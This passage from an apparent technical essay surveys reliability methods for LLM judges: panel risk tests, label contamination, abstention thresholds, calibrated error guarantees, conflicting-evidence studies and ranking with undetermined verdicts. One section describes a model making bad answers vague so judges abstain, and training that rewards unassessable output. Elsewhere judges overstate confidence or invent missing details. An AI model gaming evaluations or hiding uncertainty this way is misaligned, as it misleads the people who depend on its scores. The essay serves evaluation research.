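These corrections improve averages but can't be used to identify which of a judge's verdicts are wrong. When a whole panel makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a closer look. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) proposes using a labeled sample to decide whether a panel's agreement needs checking against sources.

They had three small models judge short factual claims, some of which they had made false by changing a number or a name. The judges first worked without sources. The method treats a panel as risky if its verdicts on false claims from the labeled sample meet three conditions:

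- The average correlation between two judges' wrong acceptances is above 0.15.
- All three judges accept a false claim more than 1.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.
- A result this extreme would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

If the panel is risky, the same three judges reassess every claim that a majority accepted, this time with a trusted source to read.

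| | Changed numbers | Changed names |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted without sources | 42.7% | 11.9% |
| False claims accepted if only disagreements are checked | 20.1% | 3.5% |
| False claims accepted with JuryProbe | 0% | 0% |
| True claims accepted with JuryProbe | 58.1% | 63.9% |
| True claims accepted if every claim is checked | 100% | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from checking claims against sources. Zhou and Lin point out that once JuryProbe flags a panel, it does exactly what a rule of checking every accepted claim would do. The labeled sample is used only to decide whether to apply that rule. Finding sources takes the most effort, and JuryProbe needs them for 50% to 62% fewer claims than checking everything would. But the team loses more than a third of the true claims, because JuryProbe never reconsiders a rejection.

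The sources in this experiment were also nearly ideal, since each directly contradicted the altered claim. In a harder test on scientific claims, a simple keyword search that returned one sentence found relevant evidence for only 30% of the false claims. The judges still accepted fewer false claims, down from 21.1% to 1.6%, but they also accepted fewer true ones, down from 59.5% to 29.5%. They were evidently rejecting claims for which they saw no support, whether or not the claims were true.

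Sources can even make judging less accurate. The panel accepted 1.3% of self-contradictory claims when it saw no sources and 13.8% when it saw a source for every claim. A judge comparing a claim with a document may overlook a flaw in the claim itself.

A labeled sample also goes out of date. The panel passed the risk test on self-contradictory claims, so the method did not change its verdicts. When Zhou and Lin replaced those claims with false claims containing changed numbers, the panel accepted 42.9% of them. Repeating the test on new labels detected the problem. Zhou and Lin do not guarantee any particular error rate; methods that do apply to pipelines that can abstain.

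### Are the anchors themselves clean?

All these methods treat the human label or the source as independent of the judges, which is increasingly doubtful. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that write code, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 test items. A model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39, so the published agreement figures mostly compare one model with another, as the study acknowledges. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also discloses that some of its measurements include model annotation and that no human audited its scoring decisions.

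Contaminated labels do the most damage when they share the judge's bias. In the example where the judge was 11 points too generous, suppose half of the 200 labels came from people who simply approved the judge's verdict. The measured bias would be about 5.5 points, and the corrected estimate would be 74.5% instead of 69%. This less accurate estimate would also have a smaller margin of error, because the judge would seem to agree with people more often.

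Retrieved documents can have the same problem. If a model writes a web page containing a false belief and a related model checks a claim against that page, the page adds no independent support. The main benchmarks in *JuryProbe* date from 2018 and 2020, before language models wrote much of what is online, so its results don't show how well the method would work with today's web pages. Zhou and Lin warn that sources may be incomplete, wrong or manipulated.

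Outside evidence can still be useful when a model helped produce it. If a model writes a unit test, the result still comes from running the program. But the model may also have chosen the test's expected output, and if it misunderstood the task, a correct program will fail. A person therefore needs to check any expected output that a model chose.

A team could accept as sources only documents that predate the judges or come from records that people keep for other purposes. It would then have fewer sources, and the keyword-search test suggests that it would reject many more true claims. To check its labels, the team could ask people to grade some of the same items again without seeing any model's verdict. If the judge agrees with 95% of the original labels but only 80% of the new ones, the original labels were probably influenced by the judge's verdicts, and the team should base its correction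 on the new ones alone.

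## Should a pipeline force a score or abstain?

Even a team with reliable anchors may have verdicts it can't settle, and its pipeline has to report something for each of them. It can give a forced score, which is a grade given whether or not the verdict is settled, or it can abstain and report the verdict as undetermined. Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of items that get a verdict.

Verdicts can be undetermined for different reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

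| Why there is no verdict | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The loop has no solution | A vouches for B, and B rejects A | Check the rules for mistakes, then anchor one of the verdicts |
| The loop has several solutions | A and B vouch for each other | Anchor either verdict |
| Evidence is missing | A judge doesn't know whether a date in an answer is right | Look it up |
| Evidence conflicts | Two good sources give different dates | Report the conflict, or find out why the sources differ |
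| Confidence is low | A judge finds two essays about equally good | Ask a stronger judge or a person |
| More than one verdict is defensible | The rubric doesn't say whether sarcasm counts as rude | Rewrite the rubric, or record every defensible verdict |

A pipeline can also leave a loop with exactly one solution undetermined, if the team has decided to accept only solutions that something outside the loop supports.

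Recording the reason next to each undetermined verdict takes little effort and helps the team decide what to do next. A solver can identify the first two reasons. For the others, the pipeline depends on the judge to report that something is wrong, and models have often given an answer instead. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for instance because of a false premise or a missing detail. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained on such questions 24% less, on average, than versions without that training. They sometimes invented the missing detail, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but a similar failure appears in newer judges.

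### When is a verdict worth the risk?

The usual rule for low confidence is Chow's, which, as Xu (2026) explains in *Cherry-pick Override*, dates from work on character recognition in 1957. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs 0.2. These could be the proportions if an error costs $5 to put right and a human check costs $1. If a verdict has probability c of being right, giving it costs 1 − c on average. The pipeline should give the verdict when that is no more than the cost of abstaining:

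1 − c ≤ 0.2, so c ≥ 0.8

Suppose a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1, a correct verdict 0, and abstaining 0.2. At 90% confidence, the average penalty for giving a verdict is 0.1, half the penalty for abstaining. At 70% confidence it is 0.3, so abstaining has the lower penalty. If the penalty for abstaining were 0.5 or more, a pass-or-fail judge should never abstain, because the more likely of the two verdicts is right at least half the time.

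One kind of error may be worse than the other. Suppose passing a broken program is five times as bad as failing a working one, and abstaining is a fifth as bad as failing a working one. The pipeline should then pass a program only when it is at least 96% likely to work, fail it when that probability is 20% or less, and abstain in between.

All of this assumes that c is the real probability of being right, but a loop can raise a judge's confidence without making the judge more accurate. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of working before anyone looks at it. Judge A puts the chance at 70%, and judge B reads A's verdict and also says 70%. A pipeline that treats these as two independent opinions squares the odds of 7 to 3 and gets 49 to 9, or 84%. That is above the threshold, but if B merely repeated A, the chance is still 70%. If A now reads B's verdict and repeats it, the same calculation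 gives 93%. Chow's rule fails completely for a model that has been trained on its own votes until it gives the same answer to every problem. If the pipeline measures confidence by how often the model's attempts agree, the model will appear certain every time.

Judges outside loops are overconfident too. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, compared the probability that judges assigned to their own choices with how often people agreed. On pairs of chatbot answers, the two differed by an average of 22 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and 37 for Mistral 7B. To get a better estimate, they prompted each judge five times, each time with five sample preferences from a different person, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This reduced the gaps to about 10 and 8 points. Sample preferences chosen at random reduced GPT-4 Turbo's gap to 11 points, so most of the improvement evidently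 didn't come from learning what people prefer.

### Judges that see a conflict and still choose a side

Low confidence is also the wrong warning sign when evidence conflicts. Xu gave judges 285 claims, each with evidence that people had collected. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The dataset's correct answer was "conflicting" for 150 claims and "insufficient" for 35.

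| Judge | Chose a side when the evidence conflicted | Chose a side when it was insufficient | Right when the evidence favored one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three older models | 18.7% | 17% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 9% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 29% | 79% |

The panel used different models than the four below it, so its lower figure doesn't show that panels help. Mistral Small 4 chose a side least often of the four, but it was also the least accurate on one-sided claims, partly because it called 18% of them conflicting.

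Judges did this even though the prompt strongly encouraged the answer "conflicting", with a list of when it applied, an instruction not to reduce a conflict to one side, and three examples. With a neutral prompt that only named the four options, the four newer judges chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

To find out whether the judges had missed the conflicts, Xu showed them the same claims and evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether there was substantial evidence on both sides. A "yes" counted only if the judge could quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they answered "yes" only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed a check on whether the question worked for them, so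 their results are inconclusive.

A direct question may prompt a judge to notice something it had overlooked, but judges also chose a side on conflicting claims just after listing the evidence for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 27 claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence for the other side.

A confidence threshold can't reliably separate verdicts that wrongly choose a side from those that correctly choose one. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 for the wrong verdicts and 0.93 for the correct ones. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.90 reduced the share of conflicting claims on which the panel wrongly chose a side from 18.7% to 10.7%, but it also reduced the share of one-sided claims the panel judged correctly from 78% to 65%.

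Voting also hid some of the conflicts. In 13 of 27 errors with complete votes, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to choose a side. When Xu instead let any single judge's report of a conflict decide the result, the panel chose a side on only 10.0% of conflicting claims, but its accuracy on one-sided claims fell to 67%.

Asking the judge separately whether the evidence conflicts looks more promising. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, this question would have flagged nearly two thirds of the wrong verdicts on conflicting claims and about a tenth of the correct verdicts on one-sided claims. A flagged claim should go to someone who can weigh the evidence. More searching would help if the evidence were insufficient, but in these cases the judge already had evidence from both sides.

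Nobody has independently checked the "conflicting" labels, so it is uncertain how many of these verdicts were really errors. Xu planned a human review but didn't complete it. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but suggested that wearing N95 masks for long periods might affect patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with a confidence of 0.96. That is wrong according to the dataset's label, though many careful readers would accept it.

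### How to guarantee an error rate

A team with some human labels doesn't have to trust a judge's stated confidence. It can find out how often people agree with the judge at each level of confidence, and set the threshold accordingly. Jung and colleagues do this with 500 labeled comparisons:

1. Choose a target, such as 90% agreement with people.
2. Start with a very high confidence threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons above it.
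3. Calculate the highest disagreement rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before this rate goes above 10%.

Step 3 protects against a lucky sample. If 200 comparisons are above the threshold, it allows at most 14 disagreements, which is 7% rather than 10%. With only 22 comparisons, it allows none.

The calculation is set up so that at least 90% of calibration samples produce a threshold that meets the target. Jung and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random splits of their data. They used three judges in sequence, starting with the cheapest and passing a comparison to the next only when the current judge wasn't confident enough.

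| | Summaries, 90% target | Chatbot answers, 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with calibrated thresholds | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Splits that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Coverage if GPT-4 Turbo's confidence is taken at face value | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| Splits that met the target | 42.0% | 0.1% |

The last two rows show results for Chow's rule using confidence figures that nobody has checked. On the chatbot answers, this version almost never met its target.

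The guarantee limits the average error rate across all accepted verdicts, but not how the errors are distributed. If 632 of 1,000 comparisons get a verdict and up to 15% of those verdicts can be wrong, there could be about 95 errors, and all of them could favor the same model.

When a judge is uncertain because it lacks information, a web search can let it score many of the answers it would otherwise abstain on. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had judges decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. An uncertain judge received three web search results, tried again, and abstained if it was still uncertain. With an error limit of 20%, this raised the coverage of one judge, Qwen3-8B (the share of answers it judged), from 7% to 82% on a set of questions taken from Google searches. But search also made judges less certain on 14% to 29% of the answers.

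Stricter limits were much harder to meet. This is the coverage when Qwen3-14B judged the answers of Qwen3-8B, with search available:

| Question set | Error limit 5% | Error limit 10% | Error limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 81% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold's error rate is below 5% requires at least 59 accepted answers with no errors. The calibration sets contained 1,000 answers each, so coverage near zero suggests that judges made mistakes even in their most confident verdicts.

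The average error rate stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. But the proof covers only thresholds fixed in advance, while the main experiments searched many pairs of thresholds for the one with the highest coverage. Badshah and colleagues also provide a more cautious version that corrects for this search.

A larger reservation is that the labels came from a third Qwen model, which compared each answer with a reference. This is easier than judging without one, but the guarantee therefore limits disagreement with that model. Coverage also depended heavily on the choice of labels. With an error limit of 15%, Qwen3-14B's coverage on Natural Questions was 56% with the model's labels and 0% when an answer had to match the reference word for word. Exact matching counted correct answers in different words as wrong, so the judge seemed to make more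 errors when it passed them.

A judge choosing the best of many answers has to divide its confidence among all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that higher confidence then no longer reliably means closer agreement with people. In their method, the judge first makes a shortlist that, 90% of the time, contains the answer people prefer. It then picks a winner only if that answer is far enough ahead for the choice to be right 90% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall target of 81%.

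With ten candidate answers and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, coverage was 64% to 72% across four datasets, and 95% to 97% of random splits met the target. A comparable one-stage method covered 50% to 58% and met the target in 72% to 79% of splits. But multiplying the figures to get the guarantee is valid only if the shortlist is at least as reliable for accepted cases as it is overall. If the shortlist omitted the preferred answer in 20% of accepted cases, the guarantee would fall to 72%. Li and colleagues checked this condition in their data but can't prove it holds elsewhere.

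All three methods need labels from outside the judge and assume that new items resemble the labeled ones. Jung and colleagues found that their thresholds still met the target more than 90% of the time when the labeled answers came from different models than the new answers. Badshah and colleagues nevertheless advise setting the thresholds again whenever the task, the judge or the model under test changes. In a training loop, the model under test changes at every step, so a guarantee established at the start may soon stop applying.

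### When more than one verdict is right

Some items have no single correct rating. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which one person can find two ratings reasonable. For example, a comment may be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another. Most studies make people choose one rating, but Guerdan and colleagues argue that people should mark every rating they find defensible.

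A forced choice loses information that more data cannot recover. Suppose 40% of people think a comment can only be called toxic, 30% think it can only be called harmless, and 30% accept either. If those who accept either choose at random, 55% of people will answer "toxic". For a second comment, suppose 55% think it can only be called toxic and 45% think it can only be called harmless. Both comments get the same split of forced answers, but 70% of people find "toxic" defensible for the first and only 55% for the second. A moderator who wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic has a much stronger case against the first.

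Forced choice can change which judge a team picks. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, the judges that looked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using all the defensible ratings. Guerdan and colleagues report that in a toxicity task with eight judges, the best one, Mistral Small, ranked second to last under forced choice.

The original data contained only forced choices, so the toxicity result depends partly on an assumption about how often people who hadn't answered "toxic" would also have accepted that label. In one analysis with five judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best if the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was best if it was 30% or 40%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that forced choices can hide the best judge more strongly than the claim that Mistral Small was best.

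The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and instruct the judge to use it whenever both ratings are reasonable. The user can then decide how to count "maybe". A moderator might count it as toxic, while a researcher estimating how much content is clearly toxic might not.

### The case for forcing a score

The most serious problem with abstention is that a model can benefit from it. Suppose a model gives 60 good answers and 40 bad ones, and the judge grades all of them correctly, for a pass rate of 60%. If the model makes 20 of the bad answers so vague that the judge abstains, and the pipeline leaves those out, its pass rate rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%, even though none of its answers has improved. Counting abstentions as failures removes this advantage, but it also penalizes good answers that the judge cannot check.

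Training has the same problem in a stronger form, because it pushes the model toward whatever earns the most reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an undetermined one earns 0.5. On a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, a real attempt earns 0.3 on average, so the model would earn more by writing something the judge can't assess. Leaving such answers out of training avoids rewarding them, but then the model learns nothing from them.

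The comparisons that judges skip also tend to be closer than the rest, so leaving them out exaggerates the differences between models. When Jung and colleagues asked several people about each comparison, an average of 90.2% chose the more popular answer where the judges had given a verdict, but only 81.5% where they had abstained. If A clearly wins 40 comparisons, B clearly wins 20 and the other 40 are close and split evenly, A's win rate is 60% over all 100 comparisons but 67% without the close ones.

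Forced verdicts on close calls can still be useful in an average. A judge that is right on 65% of them is too unreliable for any single comparison, but its verdicts are informative over hundreds of comparisons, and a labeled sample can correct its bias. This argument applies when a judge has low confidence, but not when two judges validate each other. Forced scores then depend only on the starting values, so averaging many of them adds no information.

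Some decisions can't wait. A company has to either release a model or hold it back, but it can decide without forcing every verdict involved. It may only need to know whether the model would meet the standard however the undetermined verdicts turned out.

### Ranges, partial rankings and ties

Suppose a judge passes 60 of a model's 100 answers, fails 20 and leaves 20 undetermined. The model's pass rate is 60% if all the undetermined answers are bad and 80% if they are all good. Dropping them gives 75%, which is right only if 15 of the 20 are good. However the undetermined answers turn out, the model meets a release standard of 55% and fails one of 85%. They need more work only if the standard is between 60% and 80%.

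A rival model has 70 passes, 15 failures and 15 undetermined answers, so its pass rate is between 70% and 85%. That overlaps with the first model's range of 60% to 80%, so either model could be better. The first model leads by 80% to 70% if all its undetermined answers are good and none of the rival's are. In the opposite case, the rival leads by 85% to 60%.

The team could settle the order by assuming that undetermined answers are equally likely to be good for both models. The rival would then be ahead by 5 to 10 points, whatever that likelihood is. But the team would have to defend this assumption, which fails if one model has learned to hide bad answers behind vague wording.

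These ranges hold only if every settled verdict is correct. If up to 8 of the first model's 80 settled verdicts could be wrong, its range widens to 52–88%. The ranges also exclude sampling error from the choice of questions, which adds about 9 points either way for a pass rate near 70% on 100 questions.

Rules that connect the verdicts can narrow the range of possible passes. If two reports reject each other, exactly one of them is sound in both solutions. Ten such pairs would contribute exactly ten passes, even though nobody knows which reports pass. This assumes that every report is either sound or unsound, which is doubtful for judges in a loop.

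With three or more models, a team can publish a partial ranking that includes only the comparisons whose results don't depend on the undetermined verdicts. A third model with a range of 50% to 55% would rank below the other two, whose order would remain undecided.

Calling an open comparison a tie is a mistake, because a tie means the models are equally good. It also leads to contradictions. Suppose a fourth model has a range of 81% to 90%. Its range overlaps the rival's, and the rival's overlaps the first model's, so a pipeline that used ties would rank all three as equal. But the fourth model is certainly better than the first, which can't score above 80%.

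| What the pipeline reports | Result for the first model and its rival | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 60–80% and 70–85% | Doesn't name a winner |
| Partial ranking | Order open | May leave most of the leading models unranked |
| Tie | Equal | Claims something the evidence doesn't show |
| Forced scores, with undetermined answers as failures | 60% and 70%, so the rival wins | Penalizes answers the judge can't check |
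| Escalation | Depends on what a person finds | Takes time and money |

Ranges are the safest default because readers can use them to work out the partial ranking or apply a rule for forced scores. A team that needs a single number can publish one next to the range, as long as it announces the rule for producing that number before seeing the results, since it could otherwise choose whichever rule favors its own model.

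If the ranking matters enough, the team can escalate undetermined answers to a person, possibly without escalating all 35. Each bad answer found among the first model's 20 lowers that model's maximum possible score, and each good answer found among the rival's 15 raises the rival's minimum. Once these findings total 11, the rival is certain to be ahead. Proving that the first model is ahead would take at least 26 checks, because it starts further behind.
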